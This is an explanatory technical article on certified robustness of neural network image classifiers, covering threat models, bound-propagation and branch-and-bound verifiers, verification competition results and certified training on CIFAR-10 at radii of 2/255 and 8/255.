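# How certified robustness guarantees scale with perturbation size and threat model

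## What a robustness certificate promises and how it is measured

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind and size to a particular input can alter a neural network's decision about it. Researchers took up such proofs in the 2010s, after image classifiers with excellent test scores turned out to fail on altered pictures that looked unchanged to people. A given method can certify fewer inputs as the permitted change gets larger, and how quickly that number falls depends on the network, the method of proof and the kind of change the attacker may make.

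An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. Its decision is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the decision wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every number in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can store. This changed the decision of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels.

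Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a shift of 0.007 raises the sum by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so testing a network on noisy copies reveals little about the worst case. A proof has to cover all the possible perturbed images at once, because there are too many to test individually. If each of the 150,528 inputs can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 71,000 digits.

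### Threat models and margins

The threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make. Most of the literature uses a norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance of the original. That distance is the perturbation radius, written ε or r, and the norm is the rule for measuring it. The ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input, the ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 size is how many numbers changed. For an input of two numbers, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball is a circle and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, as the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates.

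For the panda photograph, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 radius instead limits the combined size of all the changes. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Radii in different norms cannot be compared without a conversion.

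Suppose a network gives the photograph a score of 9 for "panda" and 6 for "gibbon", the runner-up. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 3. Moving the picture around inside the ball moves the margin, and the decision is safe as long as the margin stays above zero. Robustness therefore comes down to a minimisation. Write f_k(x′) for the score of class k on the altered picture x′, and y for the correct class; the quantity of interest is

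min over all x′ in the ball of [ f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′) ]

and the network is robust at this picture exactly when the minimum is positive. A verifier is a program that tries to prove it. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one settles every case if it has enough time. No sound verifier could certify GoogLeNet on the panda at 0.007, since Goodfellow and colleagues had the counterexample in hand.

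Complete verification is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues point out, and in the worst case the running time of every known complete method grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers avoid this by using a relaxation, a simpler and larger set that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the ball. The certificate is valid if the margin is positive even at the worst point in this larger set. If an incomplete verifier fails on the panda, the picture may be vulnerable, or the proof may just be too loose because the network can never reach that worst point.

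Certificates can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate always holds, while a probabilistic one relies on random sampling and holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. At that confidence, the procedure wrongly certifies a vulnerable image at most one time in a thousand, so a test of 1,000 images produces at most one false certificate on average.

Three families of method dominate the field:

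- Bound propagation carries the range of possible values forward through the network, layer by layer, until it yields a bound on the margin.
- Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input (10,000 to 100,000 of them, by the count of Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*) and converts a lopsided vote into a probabilistic certificate.
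- Lipschitz networks have a built-in cap on how fast the output can change, the Lipschitz constant, so that a large margin translates directly into a deterministic radius.

A certificate of any family holds against every attacker who stays inside the ball, including one who knows all the network's weights, but it guarantees nothing outside it. It also does not show that the network's decision is correct. A verifier can prove that a network will classify a panda as a gibbon under every perturbation in the ball.

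### From one picture to a test set

Researchers measure progress on a few standard image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28×28 pixels (784 numbers per image). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, at 32×32 pixels with three colour channels (3,072 numbers). TinyImageNet has 200 classes at 64×64 pixels (12,288 numbers), and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, usually at 224×224 pixels (150,528 numbers). Random guessing scores 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so a certified accuracy that looks low may still be well above chance.

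Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no change within ε alters the decision. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks that somebody actually tried. True robust accuracy is the share for which no successful attack exists, found or unfound, and for most networks nobody can compute it. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, give the relation between them:

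certified ≤ true ≤ empirical

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, which cannot exceed empirical accuracy, because every image with a sound certificate is truly robust and every truly robust image survives whichever attacks are run. This ordering requires that all the figures concern the same network, test images and threat model, and with a probabilistic certificate it holds only up to the stated failure rate. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker within the ball, with empirical accuracy, which concerns a fixed list of attacks.

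Most empirical figures come from two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, pulling it back whenever it leaves the ball. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with a search for the smallest change that flips the decision and a random search that needs only the network's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

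New attacks often lower empirical robustness figures, but they cannot invalidate a sound certificate. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases, and one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 31.4% to zero. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack. Two years later, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences by using automatically assembled combinations of attacks.

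### What happens as the radius grows

For a fixed network and a fixed method of proof, certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. The ball of radius 1/255 around the panda lies inside the ball of radius 2/255, so a proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one. Each correctly classified image therefore has a certified radius, the largest at which the method succeeds. Certified accuracy at r is the share of images whose certified radius is at least r.

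Published tables often do not show such a curve, though. Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. They picked the best noise level for each radius, and each noise level has its own network, so only the figures for 1.0 and 2.0 come from the same network. Clean accuracy is 67% for the network used at 0.5, 57% for the one used at 1.0 and 2.0, and 44% for the one used at 3.0. Somebody who deploys a classifier has to choose one network, and at radii where another noise level did better, its certified accuracy is no higher than the table's and may be far lower.

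Researchers working on bound propagation commonly train a new network for every radius they test. For example, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train one CIFAR-10 network for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and another for 8/255. The difference between the two certified accuracies therefore reflects both the harder proof at the larger radius and the change of network.

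### Where the lost accuracy goes

Testing a single network at several radii gives the clearest breakdown of its accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) provides such a network, a Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 with 81.1% clean accuracy. Clean minus empirical accuracy is the share of images that the attack broke. Empirical minus certified accuracy is the share left undecided because the attack failed to break them and the verifier failed to certify them.

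| ℓ2 radius | Empirical (AutoAttack) | Certified | Broken share | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 76.1% | 69.9% | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 69.7% | 55.3% | 11.4 points | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 62.6% | 40.4% | 18.5 points | 22.2 points |

For every image in the broken share, an attack has found an altered picture that the network gets wrong, so no better proof technique could certify those images for this network. The share is a minimum, since a better attack might break more. It does not show whether a differently trained network would have resisted, or whether the ball is so large that some pictures inside it really do look like another class.

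An undecided image may be robust but have too loose a proof, or it may be vulnerable in a way the attack missed. Telling these cases apart takes a complete verifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presented one fast enough to settle every MNIST test image for some small networks. For a network trained to withstand an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), 95.89% of the images were still classified correctly under a PGD attack, and an earlier certificate proved 94.18% robust. The complete verifier showed that the exact figure was 95.62%, so the loose proof accounted for 1.44 of the 1.71 undecided percentage points.

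The attack was much less reliable at larger radii. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4. It withstood PGD on 60.78% of images, while the earlier certificate covered 37.51% and the exact figure was 51.02%. The undecided share had grown to 23.27 points, of which 9.76, more than two fifths, were images that PGD should have broken. AutoAttack is stronger than the PGD of those years, so the attack's weakness probably accounts for less of the gap today, but how much is unknown for networks too large for complete verification.

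Neither share includes the clean accuracy that a network loses when it is trained to be certifiable. Measuring that loss requires a second network for comparison, and Melis and colleagues compare networks of identical architecture. Their "teacher" networks went through adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. Their "student" networks went through certified training, which also rewards the network for having a margin that a verifier can bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher has a clean accuracy of 88.67% and an accuracy of 72.41% under AutoAttack, but a strong complete verifier certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images are weak evidence for that estimate, since the verifier would fail on all ten about one time in nine even if 20% of images were certifiable,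 but they rule out anything close to 72%.

The student trained for the same radius has a certified accuracy of 65.08% and an undecided share of only 3.3 points, but its clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's. At 8/255 the undecided share shrinks to less than one point, while the loss of clean accuracy grows to 19.9 points, from 73.55% for the teacher to 53.69% for the student. A small undecided share can therefore accompany a large loss of clean accuracy. The size of that loss also depends on the network chosen for comparison. These teachers had already given up some clean accuracy for robustness, and the one trained for 8/255 scores 15 points below the one trained for 2/255 on unaltered images.

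## One small network checked by three verifiers as the perturbation grows

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand, and it already shows how a proof comes loose as the radius grows. Let its margin be

f(x₁, x₂) = 4 − ReLU(1 + x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), the usual hidden neuron in this literature, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At the unaltered input, (0, 0), both neurons return 1 and the margin is 2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of ε can move the input anywhere in the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −ε and ε.

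Both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so the margin is lowest at a corner of the square, and checking the four corners gives the true answer. At the two corners with x₁ = ε, one neuron returns 1 + 2ε and the other returns 1, so the margin is 2 − 2ε. At the two corners with x₁ = −ε, the margin never drops below 2. The network is therefore robust for every ε below 1. Checking corners fails for deeper networks, where the lowest margin can lie anywhere in the ball. The ball around a photograph of 150,528 numbers also has far too many corners to check, so verifiers need methods that work on any network.

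### Intervals and lines

Interval bound propagation, the simplest kind of bound propagation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. Both 1 + x₁ + x₂ and 1 + x₁ − x₂ lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, so each ReLU returns at most 1 + 2ε, and the margin is at least 4 − 2(1 + 2ε) = 2 − 4ε. This lower bound is positive only for ε below 1/2, which is half the true radius.

The loss comes from x₂. One neuron reaches its maximum only when x₂ = ε and the other only when x₂ = −ε, so no input maximizes both. Interval arithmetic tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that both depend on x₂. But it takes little computation, which Li and colleagues give as proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width, about the same as running the network.

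Linear bound propagation keeps the connection. It carries formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of bare ranges, at a cost that grows with the cube of the width. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known versions. For ε up to 1/2, neither neuron ever receives a negative input, so both ReLUs can be dropped from the formula:

f = 4 − (1 + x₁ + x₂) − (1 + x₁ − x₂) = 2 − 2x₁

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound is 2 − 2ε, which is exact.

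Above 1/2 both neurons become unstable, meaning that their inputs can now be negative or positive within the ball, and no single line describes a ReLU on both sides of zero. The verifier replaces it with a straight line that never lies below it. If the input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the best such line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l = 1 − 2ε and u = 1 + 2ε, so the slope is (1 + 2ε)/(4ε). Adding the lines for the two neurons gives (1 + 2ε)/(4ε) × (2x₁ + 4ε). This sum is largest at x₁ = ε, where it equals 1.5 + 3ε. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 3ε, so the method certifies every ε below 5/6.

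| ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Beyond ε = 1/2, the linear bound falls by 3 for every unit of ε, while the true minimum still falls by 2. The two lines cause all of this difference. At ε = 0.9 and the input (0.9, 0), each neuron receives 1.9 and returns 1.9, but its line allows 2.1. The two excesses of 0.2 lower the bound from 0.2 to −0.2, so the linear verifier fails to certify a robust input.

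In larger networks some neurons raise the margin, and for these the verifier needs a line that stays below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works. CROWN picks the slope by a rule of thumb, and its successor α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

### Splitting on the unstable neurons

A verifier can recover the exact answer by treating a neuron's positive and negative inputs as separate cases. At ε = 0.9, for example, the linear bound of −0.2 is inconclusive, so the verifier splits on the neuron that receives 1 + x₁ + x₂.

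If that neuron is off, it returns zero and the other returns at most 2.8, so the margin is at least 1.2. If it is on, it returns exactly 1 + x₁ + x₂, but the other neuron is still relaxed. The bound stays at −0.2 because the relaxed problem has its minimum at x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, where the line for the first neuron was already exact. This case therefore needs a second split, on the other neuron. If both neurons are on, the margin is 2 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2. If the second is off, the margin is again at least 1.2. The bound is now positive in every case, which proves the network robust at ε = 0.9. The same three cases work for every ε up to 1.

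Branch-and-bound first bounds the margin on the whole ball and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part. The method is complete because once a part has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and an actual input attains the lowest margin. At ε = 1.1, for example, the part with both neurons on has a lowest margin of −0.2 at the input (1.1, 0), which is an adversarial example.

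The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. Its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) on a yearly contest between verifiers. The program uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds for the parts, taking account of the splits already made. It also adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that rule out some of the impossible points a relaxation lets in. A technique added in 2025 discards regions already proved safe and cut the running time by more than half on some control problems.

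### Why the worst case is exponential

Two unstable neurons have four on-off combinations, and each additional unstable neuron doubles the number. With 30 there are about a billion, and with 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let the verifier settle many combinations at once, as happened above when one case needed no second split, but this is not guaranteed. The number of unstable neurons depends on the radius. The small network has none up to ε = 1/2 and two beyond it. In a network with thousands of neurons, each increase in ε can make more of them unstable, so even a modest increase can multiply the worst-case work enormously.

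Nobody expects a better algorithm to remove the exponential worst case, because complete verification is NP-complete, and no fast general method is known for any NP-complete problem. One of the contest's benchmarks, described by Kaulen and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with formulas from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values that make a formula true. The benchmark turns each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input per variable. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and a second detects any input that is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample for the network is therefore a solution of the formula. A verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all such formulas, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

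Approximating the radius is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution, no fast verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius. Linear bounds certify 5/6 of the true radius on the small network above, but on other networks that fraction can be arbitrarily small.

These results describe the worst case, and practical verifiers have become much better at easier cases. A long-standing benchmark uses 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 contest, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools also solved all 100 translated logic formulas, which have up to 100 variables.

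### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Branch-and-bound needs fewer splits when each bound is tighter, so it matters how tight a fast bound can be. Methods like CROWN treat each ReLU separately, replacing its graph with a region in the plane of its input z and output y. The smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle with sides on y = 0, y = z and the sloping line used above. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that this triangle limits how tight any method in this class can be, including several that work on a dual form of the problem. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. On the small network, the linear bound already reaches it, so no method in the class can certify a radius of 5/6 or more.

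Salman and colleagues then measured how much the barrier weakens the guarantees. They computed the best bound that the triangle relaxation allows by solving a separate optimisation problem for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of their networks is an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, no robust training and a clean accuracy of 97.95%. They tested it at three ℓ∞ radii, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For complete verification, they used the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of one hour per image. The figures below restate their error rates as accuracies.

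| ε | Survives PGD | Proved by complete verifier | Proved by best triangle bound | Proved by fast triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89.94% | 86.52% | 73.59% | 64.89% |
| 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% | 0.61% |

When the perturbation grows from 0.02 to 0.03, the network's accuracy under attack falls by about 10 points, but the accuracy certified by the best triangle bound falls by 39. At least 17 points of the loss at 0.03 are due to the looseness of the triangles, since the complete verifier certified 17 points more. The best triangle bound takes much more computation than a fast approximation of it but certifies only 1 to 10 points more, far less than the gap that remains between its certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

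The complete verifier also left more images undecided as the radius grew. After an hour per image, it had not decided 3.3% of them at 0.02, 28.2% at 0.03 and 40.7% at 0.05. Its exponential worst case had become a common problem in practice on a network with 200 hidden neurons, as the radius rose from about five to thirteen brightness steps.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful PGD attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. The gap was much smaller for MNIST networks trained to suit the relaxation, so the barrier does not limit all networks equally.

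### Relaxing several inputs or several neurons together

The barrier applies to methods that look at a ReLU's output only in relation to the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still treating neurons one at a time, by relating the output to all the separate inputs that make up z. On the small network this is enough to close the gap. For ε between 1/2 and 1, the neuron that receives 1 + x₁ + x₂ never returns more than

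1/2 + ε + x₁/(2ε) + x₂

which one can confirm by checking the four corners of the square. The other neuron obeys the same inequality with −x₂ in place of x₂. When the two are added x₂ cancels, and the sum is at most 2 + 2ε. The margin is therefore at least 2 − 2ε, the exact answer, and no split was needed. On a standard collection of networks, a fast verifier built on such inequalities outperformed the best possible triangle-based method.

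Multi-neuron relaxations constrain the outputs of several neurons jointly. They take more computation, but one can always tighten them by including more neurons. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that even including every neuron in a layer does not make a relaxation exact, settling a long-open question. By 2026 they had formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

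Their counterexample is another network with two inputs, which range from −1 to 1. Its first layer produces a pair of numbers (u₁, u₂), which can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over all possible pairs is 1. But any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. A relaxation that works layer by layer cannot exclude that point, so its lower bound is at most 0. If the margin were this expression minus 0.5, the network would be robust, but no relaxation of this kind could prove it. Larger weights in the last layer can make the error arbitrarily large.

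Constraints that span several layers at once do not make the relaxation exact in general either. Mao and colleagues show that if the constraints span only a fixed fraction of the layers, however large, the relaxation is inexact for some network. Only a relaxation of the whole network at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

They also found two ways in which joint constraints are stronger than separate ones. They build on an earlier result that triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. For a simple network of this type with inputs between 0 and 1, triangles give an upper bound of 1.5, while constraints that use both inputs give the correct maximum of 1. More generally, any function that a ReLU network can compute can also be computed by a ReLU network on which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation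 is exact. This construction is not useful as an algorithm, because building the equivalent network requires the bounds that the verifier is meant to compute.

The other advantage is that, during branch-and-bound, a verifier using the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation can sometimes close a part of the problem while some of its neurons are still unstable. Mao and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of parts is never larger than with single-neuron relaxations, and they give an example where it is exponentially smaller. It is less clear whether this saves time in practice, because each bound takes much more computation and they leave the design of a practical algorithm to later work. For now, the practical gains come from combinations like the one in α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds that are quick to compute, a limited number of cutting planes and a large number of splits.

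### What the leading verifiers settle

VNN-COMP, the contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Its results on five sets of image classifiers were as follows.

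| Image set | Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counter-example found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 residual network | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 3 binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |

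The residual networks and transformers had a time limit of 100 seconds per problem. "Unresolved" covers timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown", which the contest scores the same way, so there may be somewhat fewer timeouts than unresolved problems. In the contest's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, and the 124 it left unresolved all involve image classifiers. The track also includes aircraft controllers, database components and text filters, many of which have only a handful of inputs.

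The shares in the first three rows cover only preselected images, so they are not certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these sets for the contest, left out images that plain CROWN could already verify and, for the transformers, also those on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The remaining images are probably robust, but simple bounds cannot certify them. α,β-CROWN settled 76% of these problems in the two residual-network sets and 62.5% in the transformer set.

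The radii are small. The transformers are tested at 1/255, a single brightness step, and they are tiny models with two or three layers and clean accuracies of about 60%. The traffic-sign set is the only one of the five that lists a series of radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps), with nine problems at each. Its networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all but two of the 45 problems, so at least seven of the nine images were vulnerable even at the smallest radius. A better verifier could not have certified the problems that have counterexamples.

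Another tool, NNV, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved, many more than α,β-CROWN. For larger networks, NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Under a scoring rule that allowed for tiny rounding differences, 19 of the 190 results counted as wrong, which moved NNV from the best score on that set to the worst.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Every VGG-16 problem was settled, although the network is about 2,000 times the size of the transformers, partly because some of these problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, while others involve all 150,528 inputs. The number of unstable neurons is a better guide. The ReluSplitter set contains networks from earlier contests, rewritten to have more unstable neurons without changing the function they compute or the property to be proved. These rewritten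 networks, together with some of the originals, have at most 625,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 49 of 220 problems unresolved.

The 2026 contest was larger, with thirteen tools and 3,618 problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months. It combines most of the techniques described here, including triangle-style bounds with adjustable slopes and branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. SuperSimple finished ninth, ahead of four other tools, without ever splitting on a neuron. This deliberately basic entry runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the problem.

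The image problems barely changed in size. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets returned with 200 problems each and the same parameter counts. VGG-16, a design from 2014, was again the largest network in the contest.

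## CIFAR-10 when every pixel may change: from 2/255 to 8/255

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including a verifier's bound in the training loss. Most work on it uses CIFAR-10 and the ℓ∞ threat model, which lets the attacker change every pixel at once. The two standard radii are 2/255 and 8/255, and the share of images that any method can certify is much lower at 8/255.

### Training against an upper bound

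Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If m_k is the score of the correct class y minus the score of class k, the loss is

log(1 + sum over all k ≠ y of exp(−m_k))

which approaches zero as the correct class pulls ahead of all the others. Adversarial training computes this loss on an attacked image. The attack may miss the worst image in the ball, so the result is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training puts a verifier's lower bound in place of each m_k and so obtains an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

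The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the difference. At ε = 0.25, its margin is 2 on the unchanged input, 1.5 at the worst corner and 1.0 according to interval bound propagation (IBP). The corresponding losses are 0.13, 0.20 and 0.31. An interval loss below log 2 (about 0.69) proves that the input is robust, because the loss can only be that low if every bound is positive.

At each training step, the program computes the interval bounds for an image, turns the worst-case margins into a loss and adjusts the weights to lower it. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Starting at the full radius makes training unstable, so the program raises the radius gradually. Melis and colleagues train for one pass through the images at radius zero, then increase the radius over 80 passes for 2/255 or 120 passes for 8/255.

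Training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Jovanović and co-workers (2022) attribute this to the loss, which tighter relaxations make discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN, for instance, puts a line under each unstable neuron, with slope 0 if the negative part of the neuron's input range is longer and slope 1 if the positive part is longer. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously with the weights.

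Interval training also changes the network so that its intervals become tighter. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, a 2024 paper by Yuhao Mao and co-workers, measures tightness as the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width that IBP computes. For the two-neuron network, with ε up to 1/2, the true output range is 2 ± 2ε and IBP computes 2 ± 4ε, so the ratio is 1/2. The computed range is wider because the two contributions of x₂ cancel in the network but not in the intervals. Shrinking the weights on x₂ to zero would raise the ratio to 1. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) summarises the general result that the ratio falls with depth and width in untrained networks, and that interval training raises it once the network is wide enough.

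This tightness comes with lower clean accuracy when training relies purely on intervals, because such training suppresses too many of the cancelling contributions that a network uses to compare one part of an image with another. Interval-certifiable networks can in theory approximate any continuous function, but other theorems limit what interval proofs can achieve.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

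The leading methods now use a loss that lies between the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR (2023), for example, runs a PGD attack and then propagates intervals through a small box around the point the attack found, instead of through the full ball. This makes the bounds much tighter but leaves most of the ball unchecked.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

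With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training.

CC-DIST, which De Palma (2026) introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a second network, already adversarially trained, as a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's features, the numbers that enter the final classification layers. For each feature, the method mixes the student's value on the attacked image with the student's interval bounds for that feature to get a range, then penalises the end of the range farther from the teacher's value.

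AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also uses a teacher but does not change the interval loss. It replaces the attack loss in the MTL-IBP formula with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. This gives the student a finite target, whereas the ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin between the correct class and the others grows. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the ideal difference between the student's scores for those classes is log 8, or about 2.1.

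None of these mixed losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the trained network. Melis and colleagues first run AutoAttack on each correctly classified image. If the attack fails, they try interval bounds, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally α,β-CROWN with branch-and-bound, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The right mixture depends heavily on the radius. At 2/255, AD-CERT gives the interval loss a weight of 0.01 and uses an eight-step attack. At 8/255, the weight is 0.5 and the attack takes a single step. Too much or too little weight lowers certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising.

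### A plateau at the larger radius

Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with earlier methods. Most of the figures for those methods come from a common benchmark, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024). All the methods except SortNet use the same seven-layer ReLU network, and each radius has its own trained network.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
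|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer ReLU methods certify 8 to 9 points more than plain IBP, but at 8/255 all five ReLU methods are within 0.6 points of each other. Differences this small mean little, because certified accuracy also varies between training runs. When Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP from three different random starts, its certified accuracy averaged 35.05% with a standard deviation of 0.90 points. At 8/255, the newer methods have mainly improved clean accuracy.

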